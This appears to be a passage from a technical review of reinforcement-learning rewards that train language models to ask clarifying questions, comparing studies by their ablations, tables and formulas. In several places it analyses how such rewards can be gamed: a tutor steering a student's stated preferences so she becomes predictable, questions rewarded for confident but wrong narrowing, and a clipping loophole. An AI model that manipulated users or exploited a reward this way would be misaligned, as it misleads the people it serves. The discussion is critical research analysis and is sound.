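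Deng and colleagues do not say how they scored silence in this ablation, so the cause of the silence is unclear. The gap between the two clarifiers is about three retail tasks and four airline tasks, and two training runs with identical rewards might differ by as much. The experiment therefore doesn't show that measuring a gain works better than measuring the final probability, though the subtraction does provide a natural score for asking nothing.

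In a comparison that is easier to interpret, they trained a clarifier with rewards from a language model that judged the quality of each question. This clarifier and the likelihood-gain clarifier both completed 18.3 percent of the retail tasks, but on the airline tasks it completed 8 percent and the likelihood-gain clarifier completed 17.3 percent. Both had been trained only on retail tasks. The judge may have given high rewards to questions that merely looked good, though the airline difference is again fewer than five tasks.

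### One reward for how to ask and another for when

Li and colleagues, whose tax example opened this account, keep the outcome reward and add two others in a method they call CIGAsk. One is the likelihood gain that a frozen scorer computes for the correct answer. The other is a bonus for the decision to ask. It relies on labels in the training data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

| Request | The model asks | The model does not ask |
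|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Since GRPO compares attempts at the same request, only the difference within each row affects training. Failing to ask about an ambiguous request lowers the bonus by 0.6, twice the 0.3 reduction for asking about a clear one.

Li and colleagues test mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, with 1,952 test requests. They score the model by F1, which measures word overlap and runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the results of removing each reward from the 7B model. The third column covers only conversations in which the model asked at least one question.

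| Rewards in addition to the outcome | F1 | F1 after asking | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | .795 | .768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Bonus only | .744 | .700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Gain only | .736 | .733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | .683 | .657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model seldom asks questions when it is trained without the bonus. Without the gain, it still asks about most of the ambiguous requests, but its answers after asking are worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns how to ask from the gain and when to ask from the bonus.

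This division follows partly from how they compute the advantages. The program standardises question gains within a group, separately from the rewards at the end of the conversation. Suppose two attempts ask questions that gain 1.5 and 0.5 nats, and three attempts ask nothing. The average gain is 1 nat because the comparison excludes the three attempts without questions. The program therefore reinforces the better question and discourages the other, although both helped. If only one attempt asks a question, its gain equals the average, so it gets no credit. The gain can therefore teach the model to prefer one question to another, but it gives little direct encouragement to ask. Deng and colleagues' clarifier could learn both whether to ask and which question to ask from a single reward, because not asking counted as zero in the same comparison.

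The separation is less clean in practice, because removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In some failures, the model asked a question and then invented the user's reply instead of waiting for it. In others, it only restated the request. The comparison of F1 after asking is also weak because each version chose which requests to ask about. The full model asked about more requests that were clear, which may have been easier to answer.

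An experiment on a 3B model gives better evidence that the gain improves the questions. Li and colleagues trained the model with and without the gain, keeping the bonus and the same random seed in both cases. The two versions asked about equally often, but without the gain, F1 after asking fell almost to zero.

At 7B, better questions can't explain the whole effect of the gain reward. If 16 percent of the test requests are ambiguous, as Li and colleagues report for the dataset, the model with neither extra reward asked questions on about 4 percent of all requests, and the model with only the gain reward did so on about 6 percent. So few conversations could not have raised the overall F1 from .683 to .736. Most of the improvement must have come from requests that the model answered directly, where the average F1 rose from about .68 to .74, even though the gain reward is zero for those attempts.

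Training with the gain may have indirectly improved the model's reading of tables, or one run may have gone better than the other by chance. Li and colleagues trained each version once, with a single seed. The test set is large enough that the choice of requests would typically move F1 by only about .01, but this doesn't account for variation between training runs. In their test of different bonus sizes, a bonus of 0.1 gave an F1 of .702 and one of 0.5 gave .703, both lower than the .736 with no bonus. Unless only a bonus close to 0.3 helps, F1 must vary by several hundredths between training runs, which is about the size of the effects in the ablation.

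The improvement from the whole method is much larger. The same model trained only to imitate example conversations scored .581 and never asked a question. When Li and colleagues retrained their model on two other datasets, F1 on questions about passages rose from .638 to .724, and the share of exactly right answers on ambiguous trivia rose from 11 to 51 percent. In the trivia dataset, 79 percent of requests are ambiguous, so a model that never asks questions is at a severe disadvantage.

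About six in ten of the full model's clarifying questions on PACIFIC are still needless, because it asks them on 26 percent of clear requests, which are far more common than ambiguous ones. This may depend on the model. Gemma-2-9B, given the same training, had a similar F1 of .774 and asked for clarification on about 81 percent of the ambiguous requests and only 3 percent of the clear ones. On ordinary trivia outside the training data, the Qwen model asked for clarification on about 6 to 9 percent of questions, and it answered as accurately as before when it had to reply directly.

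### Asking the user or checking the records

An agent with tools can often find missing information without asking the user. Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label 19,022 moments of uncertainty in τ-bench conversations and corrected the labels by hand. In 89 percent of these moments, the agent could find the missing information in the customer's records, the company's rules or the earlier conversation, or could calculate it. The other 11 percent needed something only the user could supply, such as a preference between two flights.

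Deng and colleagues tell their clarifier not to ask for data that the tools can retrieve, but their reward does not enforce this. If the goal contains an order number that isn't yet in the conversation, asking the customer for it earns a high reward even if the agent could have looked it up.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' system, PROUR, decides where to look before it writes a query. At each step, a frozen language model proposes five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions under each. If p_k is the list of probabilities under interpretation k, and p̄ is the average of the K lists, then the entropy of the next action splits into two parts:

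$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement between interpretations}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{uncertainty within each one}}$$

Suppose a customer asks for a "later" flight, which could mean later the same day or on another day. If the agent is certain which search to run under each interpretation, and the searches differ, the disagreement is 1 bit and the uncertainty within each interpretation is zero. Only the customer can settle this, so the agent should ask. Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether the ticket allows changes, so under both interpretations it is equally likely to make the change or refuse it. The disagreement is zero and the uncertainty within each interpretation is 1 bit. Asking the customer what they want would not help, but checking the airline's rules would.

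If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, PROUR asks the user a question. Otherwise, if the remaining uncertainty exceeds a second threshold, it checks the records. If neither threshold is exceeded, the agent acts. The researchers chose the thresholds using 240 labelled decisions from retail conversations.

A trained Qwen3-1.7B then writes the query. Its reward is again the length-adjusted likelihood gain, but the target is the user's goal when the query is a question to the user, and the next tool call in a reference solution when the query is about the records. The program compares only queries of the same type in the same situation, so the model never learns from the reward whether to ask the user or check the records. The thresholds determine that choice, and the reward mainly trains the wording of the query. Extending the reward to the choice would not be straightforward, because the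 gain in probability for a long description of a goal is not comparable with the gain for a short tool call.

The table gives the average success over retail and airline tasks with a Qwen3-8B agent.

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.4% |
| PROUR, checking the records only | 22.9% |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 25.2% |
| PROUR with an untrained 1.7B query writer | 22.5% |
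| PROUR with the trained 1.7B query writer | 28.2% |
| PROUR with untrained DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the query writer | 28.8% |

Training the query writer added 5.7 points, about as much as the rest of the system had added to the agent alone. As in Deng and colleagues' experiment, training brought a small model close to a much larger one. The test uses the same numbers of tasks, so the gain again amounts to only about three retail tasks and four airline tasks, though the results are averages over three runs. With stronger agents, the trained writer led an untrained 8B model by only 1 to 2 points.

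Only asking the customer helped more than only checking the records, although most of the uncertain moments concerned information in the records. The number of such moments is evidently a poor guide to their importance. An agent may be able to look up a missing order number later, but no later lookup will reveal which of two flights the customer prefers. Choosing between asking and checking also takes about 30 model calls at every decision to estimate the uncertainty.

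### What the training environment has to supply

Likelihood gain requires a written answer, which researchers obtained in several ways. Andukuri and colleagues used GPT-4 to write gold responses, though in a smaller test Llama-3-8B did nearly as well with gold responses it had written itself, with a win rate of 65 percent instead of 66. Deng and colleagues had a language model rewrite τ-bench's task descriptions as plain statements of the customer's goal. Li and colleagues needed a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every request, and Li, Zhang and colleagues needed a reference tool call, which they acknowledge may not be the only valid one. Rewards that count facts instead of probabilities also need the desired answer in advance. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, for example, scores a finished conversation by how completely it covers the pieces of that answer. Records of real conversations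 seldom include a statement of what the user wanted.

The experiments also depend on a simulated user who knows the goal and answers accurately. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o with smaller models during training. With a 7B simulated user, F1 on PACIFIC was .783, close to the .795 achieved with GPT-4o. With a 3B user, it fell to .677, and the trained model asked about only 46 percent of the ambiguous requests. When the researchers checked eight conversations by hand, the 7B user had answered in line with its hidden intent every time and the 3B user only once. For example, when asked which expense it meant, the 3B user named research and development, although its instructions specified selling and administrative costs. Such a reply makes the correct answer less probable, so training penalises a good question.

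A trained model may also adapt to its simulated user. The win rate of Andukuri and colleagues' model fell from 72 percent to 65 and 62 percent when two other models played the personas, though those models may have been worse at the role. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses a judge model to check how often its simulated user reveals details only when asked, and about one at a time. This check makes the training more reliable, but likelihood gain still assumes the user has a fixed goal, whereas someone who asks for a later flight may not have decided how much later.

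## Experiments that reward a narrower belief or a shorter list of candidates

When a user asks for a good comedy, there may be no correct answer whose likelihood a training program can measure. Several groups have instead rewarded questions for narrowing the possibilities, whether or not the right one remains. This reward could teach a model to be confidently wrong unless something else in the training prevents it.

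### Measuring belief through repeated recommendations

Bai and colleagues find out what a model believes about a user's taste by asking it for recommendations several times. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, reads the conversation so far and writes five lists, each with the five films it thinks the user would most like to watch. The program gives each film r a probability that depends on how often it appears and how high:

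$$p(r) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{film } r \text{ is in place } j \text{ of list } i]}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

Second place counts 63 percent as much as first, and fifth place 39 percent. The program then computes the entropy of these probabilities. The entropy is 4.55 bits if the lists have no films in common. If all five lists are identical, it is still 2.23 bits, because each list contains five different films. A conversation can therefore reduce the entropy by at most 2.32 bits.

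Bai and colleagues compared two versions of the reward. The first is the drop in entropy from just before the model's reply to just after the user's next message. The second is the drop from just before the reply to the end of the conversation, which lasts at most five turns. The second version credits a question for useful questions that follow from it, but also for good luck later in the conversation.

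Claude Sonnet 4 played the users, following human conversations from the INSPIRED and ReDial datasets. At each turn the small model wrote two replies, and the program labelled the one with the larger entropy reduction as better. Bai and colleagues trained the small model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. For comparison, they labelled the same pairs with the reward from an earlier method, CollabLLM. That reward is higher for recommending the right film and for replies that a language model judges to be interactive, with a small penalty for length.

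The table shows how often the simulated conversations reached the right film.

| Reward used to label the pairs | INSPIRED | ReDial |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.5% | 25.4% |
| CollabLLM | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Entropy reduction over one turn | 27.9% | 31.6% |
| Entropy reduction over the rest of the conversation | 27.0% | 32.8% |

INSPIRED has only 99 test conversations, so the best entropy reward's lead over CollabLLM is about one conversation. On ReDial, with 1,036 conversations, the lead is about 29. Looking further ahead helped on ReDial but not on INSPIRED, so it is unclear which version is better. When the models had to list five films after reading part of a human conversation, the right film was on the list about 5 percent of the time with each of the three rewards. The advantage on ReDial therefore seems to come from how the models conduct the conversation.

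The entropy reward does not measure whether the model lists the right film. A reply that led the model to list the same five blockbusters every time would earn the highest reward, even if the user disliked all of them. Bai and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that recommendations tend to be better when uncertainty is lower. In 300 of the human conversations, they found that entropy fell by an average of only 0.04 bits per turn. This is small compared with the differences in reward between replies. In one example, two replies to the same request for a comedy earned 1.73 and 0.73 bits. Some of that difference may be noise, since five lists give only a rough estimate of the entropy, and the researchers did not try larger samples.

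The right film still influenced the training data. Bai and colleagues generated the conversations with the CollabLLM reward, which uses the right film to help decide which of two replies to continue from. They then relabelled the pairs of replies by entropy. The simulated user also ended the conversation as soon as the model recommended the right film. The conversations and results could have been different if neither the reward nor the simulated user had used the right film.

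### A prior counted from published diagrams

The belief can also be stored outside the language model. In *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Nous, to ask users what a scientific diagram should look like before an image generator draws it. The training program keeps a table of probabilities for each attribute of the diagram, such as layout, colours, and the number of components and the connections between them.

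A prior is the belief held before any questions. Sun and colleagues get theirs by counting how often each option occurs in 1,000 diagrams from published papers. Suppose 500 of these are flowcharts, 250 are cycles and 250 are hierarchies. The prior probabilities are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy of the layout is 1.5 bits. When the user names a layout, the program sets its probability to 1 and the entropy of the layout falls to zero. The reward for a question is therefore the total prior entropy of the attributes that the reply settles:

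$$r = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{settled}} H(V_i)$$

where V_i is attribute i. Asking about the layout earns 1.5 bits whichever layout the user names. With likelihood gain, "flowchart" would earn 1 bit and "cycle" 2 bits. If users want the three layouts as often as they occur in the corpus, the average is again 1.5 bits.

Counting takes little work and shows which details vary between diagrams and are therefore worth asking about. But the counts come from published diagrams rather than from the user. Computer science was the largest group of source papers, at 43 percent, so the prior may suit a programmer better than a biologist.

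Sun and colleagues also treat the attributes as independent. Suppose two attributes each have two equally common options, and one always determines the other. The true uncertainty is 1 bit, but the program counts 2. After the user has settled the first attribute, the program still awards 1 bit for a needless question about the second. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage redundant questions. Assuming independence may also inflate their totals. Nous gains an average of 120.5 bits per conversation, yet the paper puts the number of possible diagrams at more than 35,000, and 35,000 equally likely diagrams would have an entropy of only about 15 bits. Either the number of possible diagrams is vastly larger than 35,000, or the program counts much of the information more than once.

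Sun and colleagues trained Nous, which started as Qwen3-8B, by applying GRPO to a fixed collection of questions that other models had written. A simulated user with the full description of a diagram answered each question. The rewards were noisy. In one printed example, five of the eight questions in a group ask, in nearly the same words, what scientific concept the diagram illustrates, yet their rewards range from 6.78 to 16.83. The simulated user must have given more details in some replies than in others, or the program must have interpreted the replies differently. Since the group average is 7.71, training encourages one wording and discourages another that means the same thing. Over all 11,851 examples, this noise should partly cancel out.

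The table compares Nous with three other models on 100 new diagrams. The drawing score runs from 0 to 1 and combines six measures, including how accurately and completely the finished drawing matches the original diagram.

| Model | Turns | Information gained | Drawing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted with example questions | 22.6 | 93.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to imitate the best questions | 17.1 | 94.3 | 0.72 |
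| Nous, rewarded for the number of attributes settled | 13.6 | 97.1 | 0.63 |
| Nous, rewarded for entropy reduction | 20.3 | 120.5 | 0.76 |

Nous was trained to increase the quantity in the information column, so the drawing score is better evidence. Human judges also preferred the drawings based on Nous's descriptions. With one of the two image generators, Nous won 68 percent of its comparisons against the other models, and GPT-5 with examples won 45 percent.

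Sun and colleagues conclude that the entropy reward is essential, because a reward that counts attributes teaches the model to ask broad questions of little value. But better questions account for only about half of the entropy-trained model's final lead of 23 bits, and the other half came from asking more questions. The model trained by counting stopped after an average of 13.6 turns, at which point the entropy-trained model had gained roughly 110 bits.

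The program does not check that the value it enters in the table is the one the user wanted. If it misreads "cycle" as "hierarchy", the entropy of the layout still falls to zero and the question earns its full reward. Sun and colleagues rely on the simulated user's standardised replies to prevent such errors. They also trained one version of Nous with a vague simulated user and another with one who added irrelevant remarks, and both versions gained almost as much information as the original. They describe the reward as naturally immune to noise because an irrelevant remark does not settle any attribute. Neither simulated user gave false replies, which would settle an attribute incorrectly.

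Ten people also tried Nous, each describing 100 reference images. They averaged 17.3 turns, fewer than the simulated user, because they often mentioned several details at once. The drawing score was almost the same, at 0.75. Nous therefore works with human wording, but the participants were looking at the image they had to describe, which is easier than deciding what a new diagram should contain.

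### A judge that counts the remaining candidates

Yang and colleagues, whose model asks which object in a video the user means, base their reward on a judge model's count of the remaining candidates. The reward for narrowing the list has two parts:

$$\frac{\log_2 N_0 - \log_2 N_K}{\log_2 N_0} \;+\; \frac{\text{number of questions that shortened the list}}{K}$$

Here N_0 is the number of candidates at the start, and N_K the number left after all K questions.

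One example shows why both parts of the reward matter. A user asked for "the person that spins and makes a slight jump" in a video of three dancers. One model asked whether the target was on the left, in the middle or on the right, and the user replied "the one on the right". This left one candidate, but the model still asked what the dancer was doing and repeated the question about position twice, until it reached the limit of five questions. If the judge counts correctly, the first part of the reward is 1, because only one candidate remains, but the second part is 1/5. The fully trained model asked the same first question and then marked the dancer on the right, which earns 1 for both parts.

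The formula does not always give the shortest conversation a higher reward. With four candidates, a model could ask two questions that each halve the list, or three that each eliminate one candidate. Both earn the full reward, because every question shortens the list and only one candidate remains at the end.

Unlike Bai and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, Yang and colleagues combine this reward with one that depends on the true target. This localisation reward is based on comparing the position the model marks with the position of the object the user meant. It has four parts, each worth at most about one point, while the two narrowing parts count for half a point each. A model that narrows the list to the wrong object therefore misses most of the total reward.

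Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can process video, on only 120 examples and tested it on 1,500 ambiguous requests. The score, out of 100, measures how well the marked region matches the true object.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4 |
| Localisation reward only | 46.4 |
| Localisation and entropy reduction | 47.5 |
| Localisation and share of useful questions | 48.3 |
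| Localisation and both narrowing rewards | 48.9 |
| All of these and feedback on individual tokens | 52.0 |

The localisation reward accounts for 16 of the 21.6 points gained. The entropy term adds 1.1 points on its own, and only 0.6 if the program already rewards the share of useful questions. The last row also uses written advice from the judge to determine which tokens to reinforce more strongly, which adds 3.1 points, more than the two narrowing rewards together. However, the narrowing rewards do shorten the conversations, from an average of 3.8 questions to 2.8.

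The judge returns only the number of remaining candidates, so the program cannot detect mistakes such as dropping the true object from the list. The same model also plays the user during training. When Yang and colleagues replaced this 32-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one, the final score fell from 52.0 to 45.3, slightly below the score for the localisation reward alone with the larger model. The smaller model may have given worse answers, counted less accurately, or both.

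In a test with 150 requests, five people took the simulated user's place and answered the trained model's questions. The trained model scored 55.1 with them and 53.6 with the simulated user on the same requests. The untrained model scored 33.9 with people. As in the diagram study, the participants knew exactly which object they had to describe, because a red outline marked it.

### Rewarding a better picture of the user

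An assistant may also need to learn about the user, such as whether a student learns better from stories or from practical exercises. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of a new user whose history is unavailable. It adds a reward for conversations that improve the accuracy of a user model, which infers the user's traits from what has been said. Because accuracy depends on the user's true traits, the assistant does not get this reward for confidence in a wrong guess.

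Such a reward can be based on the improvement in accuracy or the level of accuracy after each turn. As with Deng and colleagues' clarifier, this choice makes no difference when the training program compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, but it matters when the program adds up the rewards over a whole conversation. Suppose the user model initially gives the student's true learning style a probability of 0.5, and one good question raises this to 1.

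| Conversation | Total reward for the level | Total reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Asks in turn 1, ends after 5 turns | 5 | 0.5 |
| Asks in turn 5, ends after 5 turns | 3 | 0.5 |
| Asks in turn 1, ends after 10 turns | 10 | 0.5 |

Rewarding the level of certainty encourages the assistant to ask early, which is useful, but also to prolong the conversation after it has learned everything it needs. Rewarding improvement in certainty encourages neither by itself, but it does encourage asking early if the program discounts later rewards.

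An assistant could also make a user easier to predict by influencing them. For example, a tutor might praise stories until the student says she prefers them. The user model would become more certain, so a reward for entropy reduction would encourage this. A reward for accuracy would penalise the tutor if the training data recorded that the student really prefers practical exercises. But if the program took her later statements as the truth, the accuracy reward would also encourage the tutor to influence her.

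### Cheaper rewards that need no belief

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward questions without using probabilities. They use 519 writing tasks described by professionals in 25 fields, such as medicine and law. The model sees the document's aim and the facts to use, but not the recommended procedure or the required format. A simulated user sees everything, including what is hidden from the model, and lists the hidden sentences it would need to answer each question. A question earns 1 if the list contains at least one sentence and 0 otherwise.

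This is a crude measure. A question that reveals one minor detail earns as much as one that reveals five important requirements. The formula also does not remove a sentence from the hidden set after the user reveals it, so asking the same question again would earn another point.

The reward nevertheless worked well with Qwen2.5-7B. The model asked up to five questions, and GPT-4o wrote the document. A language model then checked what share of the required items the document contained. This share was 0.65 with questions from the model trained with this reward, 0.50 with the untrained model's questions, and 0.46 with questions from a model trained on example conversations. The improvement over the untrained model was large in social science, from 0.65 to 0.83, but small in technology, from 0.48 to 0.53. The simple reward may work partly because the required items come from the hidden format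 instructions, so questions that reveal those instructions contribute directly to the document's score.

*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question before the user has answered it. Its model clarifies users' requests to research agents, which may spend half an hour reading web pages before they write a report, so a misunderstanding wastes much more time than in an ordinary chat. In one example, a user asks for a report about research agents but cares only about commercial products.

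Luo and colleagues collected hidden intents by removing details from 50 detailed requests and by analysing the criteria for grading the reports. From these they generated 2,347 turns of conversation. An embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares each question with the intents that the model should ask about next. The reward is

$$2\,\max_{i}\,\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(i)\big) + R_{\text{format}}$$

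where φ(x) is the embedding of the question and φ(i) that of intent i. The cosine is higher when the two are more similar. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more.

After a first round of training on the prepared conversations, the model repeated itself, asked irrelevant questions and did not adapt to the user's replies. Luo and colleagues therefore trained it further with a simulated user and penalized repetition and irrelevance. They report that the final model discovers more of what users want than the clarification steps built into commercial research agents, and that it leads to better reports. The benefit was larger with more capable research agents.

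Scoring the question alone avoids noise from lucky or wordy replies. But two sentences on the same topic often have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. If the user wants a report on commercial products, "Should I focus on open-source products?" may score almost as well as a neutral question about which products to cover.

### Whether the narrower belief was correct

The table shows where the truth enters each information reward and how the researchers checked the result.

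| Study | What the information reward checks | How the researchers tested the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Only that the film lists become more alike | Whether the conversation reached the right film |
| Sun and colleagues | Only that the reply settles an attribute | Comparison of the finished drawing with the original |
| Yang and colleagues | Only that the judge counts fewer candidates | Comparison of the marked region with the true object |
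| Wan and colleagues | That the user model infers the user's true traits | The reward itself uses the true traits |
| Huang and colleagues | That the reply draws on a hidden fact | Share of required items in the finished document |
| Luo and colleagues | That the question resembles a true intent | Intents discovered and quality of the reports |

For the first three, the information reward is based on the assumption that the narrower belief is correct. The researchers tested this assumption only indirectly, through the final results. Those results improved, so the rewards cannot have badly misled the models overall. But an average improvement could hide many questions that were rewarded for removing the right answer.

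A direct test would record what happened to the right answer after each rewarded question. Bai and colleagues could count how often the right film appeared in the lists before and after the reply. Sun and colleagues could compare each value in their table with the original diagram, and Yang and colleagues could ask the judge to name the remaining candidates instead of counting them. None of the three papers reports such a test, although all three teams had the right answers during training.

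## Ablations on weighting information gain against task success

Training with both an information reward and an outcome reward requires choosing how much weight to give each. With too little weight on information, the model learns almost nothing from groups of attempts that all fail, while too much may teach it to gather information without finishing the task. Researchers have tested this balance by changing the weight, removing one of the rewards, and letting the weight vary from group to group.

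### A weight that depends on the outcomes

Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO, their method of rewarding shifts in the next action, on three sets of tasks. UserGym has eight environments, including travel planning, persuasion and a guessing game. The researchers trained on five and kept three for testing. In ColBench, the model asks a simulated user what a Python function should do and then writes it, and ten hidden tests check the code. τ²-Bench extends τ-bench with telephone support, where the customer also has tools and the agent may have to ask them to change a setting on their phone.

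The trained models were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, and each model made five attempts at each request. Early in training, all five attempts had the same outcome for many requests.

| Tasks | Maximum turns | Unanimous groups, Qwen2.5-7B | Unanimous groups, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserGym | 16 | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| ColBench | 10 | 31.3% | 34.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 50 | 76.3% | 81.2% |

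GRPO learns nothing from the outcomes in these groups, so this is where an information reward has the most to add. InfoPO standardises the two rewards separately, which means subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then combines the results:

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\, g\, A_{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\sigma/T}}$$

The weight β is fixed. The gate g shrinks the information term as the outcomes in a group begin to differ. The gate depends on σ, the standard deviation of the outcome rewards, and on T, which sets how fast the gate closes. The table gives the value of g for five attempts that each earn 1 or 0.

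| Successful attempts | σ | Gate with T = 0.5 | Gate with T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.0003 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.00006 |

Kong and colleagues set T to 0.5 for UserGym and ColBench. With right-or-wrong outcomes, the gate then falls only from a half to about a quarter. For τ²-Bench they set T to 0.05, so a single success among five attempts is enough to turn the information reward off. They set β to 0.5 for UserGym, 0.3 for ColBench and 0.1 for τ²-Bench. Since the gate is never above a half, the information term's largest weights are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively.

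The gate also helps when outcomes barely differ. If four attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, standardising makes the advantage as large as it would be for a much bigger gap. The gate uses the original scores, which are almost equal, so it stays near a half and the information reward still contributes.

### Removing the gate or the outcome reward

The table shows the average score over all tasks. The last row shows the best of three other GRPO-based methods that the researchers trained for comparison.

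| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without standardised information rewards | 0.400 | 0.443 |
| InfoPO without the outcome reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best other method | 0.410 | 0.416 |

These averages mix different scales. Most of the thirteen scores are shares between 0 and 1, but one UserGym environment is scored by total reward, which reaches up to 1.89, and that score makes up almost a third of InfoPO's sum with Qwen2.5-7B. The order of the 7B averages stays the same without that environment: 0.335 for InfoPO, 0.283 without the gate, 0.217 without the outcome reward and 0.185 without training.

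Removing the outcome reward hurts performance the most. Without it, Qwen3-4B ended up slightly worse than before training. Deng and colleagues' clarifier improved without an outcome reward, but its reward was based on the customer's true goal, and a separate agent carried out the task. Kong and colleagues' information reward only measures whether a reply influenced the next action, so without the outcome reward, nothing in the training distinguishes a right action from a wrong one.

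Without the gate, InfoPO did no better than the other methods with the 7B model and only slightly better with the 4B model, so adding an information reward was not enough on its own. It is also uncertain how much the information reward contributes to the full method's results, because no ablation sets β to zero and the other methods differ from InfoPO in several ways, such as which attempts they discard.

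The experiment also doesn't show that the weight has to vary. If removing the gate leaves a fixed weight of β, the information reward counts for at least twice as much as before in every group. With UserGym's settings, its weight in a group with mixed outcomes would be 0.5 instead of about 0.15. In another test, Kong and colleagues found that results were stable for β between 0.1 and 0.5 but much worse at 2.0. With the gate and T = 0.5, a β of 2.0 gives mixed groups a weight of 0.55 to 0.62, close to the 0.5 that UserGym would have without the gate. Too much weight in mixed groups could explain the poor results both without the gate and at a β of 2.0, and a small fixed weight might have worked as well as the gate.

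The gate seems to make training more stable. Training runs collapsed more often without it, where a collapse means that the final score was less than half the run's best score. In a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated web shop, where there is no user to question, a 1.5B model kept improving when trained with InfoPO but collapsed when trained with ordinary GRPO.

With the 7B model, InfoPO helped least on τ²-Bench, where it should have helped most if unanimous groups were the main obstacle. On ColBench, it raised the share of programs that passed every test to 42.6 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for the best other method. On τ²-Bench, its lead was about one percentage point in each domain, and the paper gives two different scores for airline tasks, one of which would erase the lead. Using GPT-4.1 as the simulated user during the test raised the same model's τ²-Bench score from 17.3 to 21.5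 percent, a gain several times InfoPO's lead. An information reward can rank failed attempts but cannot show the model what a successful one looks like. τ²-Bench also had the smallest information weight and has only 178 training tasks.

### More questions at first, then fewer

On UserGym and ColBench, the number of turns in InfoPO's conversations rose early in training and then fell, so the reward for information did not keep making conversations longer. The model's messages also became steadily shorter. With UserRL, a comparison method, conversations shortened from the start, which Kong and colleagues interpret as the model learning to act before it had enough information. InfoPO's conversations also shortened from the start on τ²-Bench, but there the reason was that the untrained model's conversations were full of repetition.

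Standardising the information rewards helps to prevent endless questions. The standardised rewards in a group add up to zero, so the model cannot raise the total by asking more, and training discourages any question whose gain is below average. As training went on, the gains became concentrated in the first few turns. The average gain grew, but its share of the total advantage shrank. Without the gate, conversations lasted 13.5 turns on average instead of 10.4, and the average response was a third longer.

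### A fixed weight in Twenty Questions

Auzina and colleagues used a fixed weight for the belief reward in their guessing game. Training was stable at a weight of 0.05, worked best at 0.1, and collapsed at 0.5 and above. The collapse may have happened because a few huge gains can dominate an update, even though most are much smaller. At a weight of 0.5, the largest gain would be worth about 12 points, six times the reward for winning.

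The researchers also compared five ways of treating the gains before adding them to the other rewards:

- leaving them unchanged
- squeezing them into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function
- measuring them against a slowly updated copy of the model
- cutting negative gains to zero
- cutting negative gains to zero and rescaling the rest to a fixed range

Setting negative gains to zero worked best, and rescaling the remaining gains made the results slightly worse. The other three treatments did clearly worse. Squeezing the gains with tanh removes useful differences, because it turns a gain of 3 nats into 0.995 and a gain of 10 nats into almost exactly 1. Auzina and colleagues think the unchanged gains failed because large negative values outweighed the reward for winning.

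For example, suppose the model asks one question on the same turn in each of sixteen games, and loses them all. Eight of the questions gain 1 nat, seven gain nothing, and one loses 22 nats, perhaps because of a misleading reply.

| Gain | Advantage with unchanged gains | Advantage after cutting negative gains to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat (eight questions) | +0.34 | +1 |
| 0 (seven questions) | +0.16 | −1 |
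| −22 nats (one question) | −3.86 | −1 |

Without clipping, training reinforces the seven useless questions along with the eight good ones, and the outlier accounts for most of the update. When the gains are clipped, training separates the good questions from the useless ones.

### Why clipping can help and still break the guarantee

Clipping negative gains breaks the shaping theorem's guarantee, because a model could earn a reward by losing confidence and regaining it. This is consistent with the experiment, which measured how well a small model learned in a limited number of steps. The theorem is about which behaviour earns the most once learning is complete, so a reward with a flawed optimum can still guide the model better during training.

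The guarantee never applied to Auzina and colleagues' method, because their model scores itself and its games can end with different levels of confidence. The program also divides the rewards by a different standard deviation on each turn, so the rewards would not add up to the total change in belief even without clipping.

The credit assignment also makes the loophole hard to learn. When one question lowers the model's confidence and the next restores it, only the second earns a belief reward. To exploit this, the model would have to ask the harmful question for the sake of the later reward. But each question is credited only with its own gain and the final outcome, so the harmful question earns less than one that made progress, and training discourages it. Crediting each question with all later gains would make the loophole easier to find. Clipping still encourages overconfidence, which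 the success rate in a guessing game may not reveal.

### How standardising changes a weight

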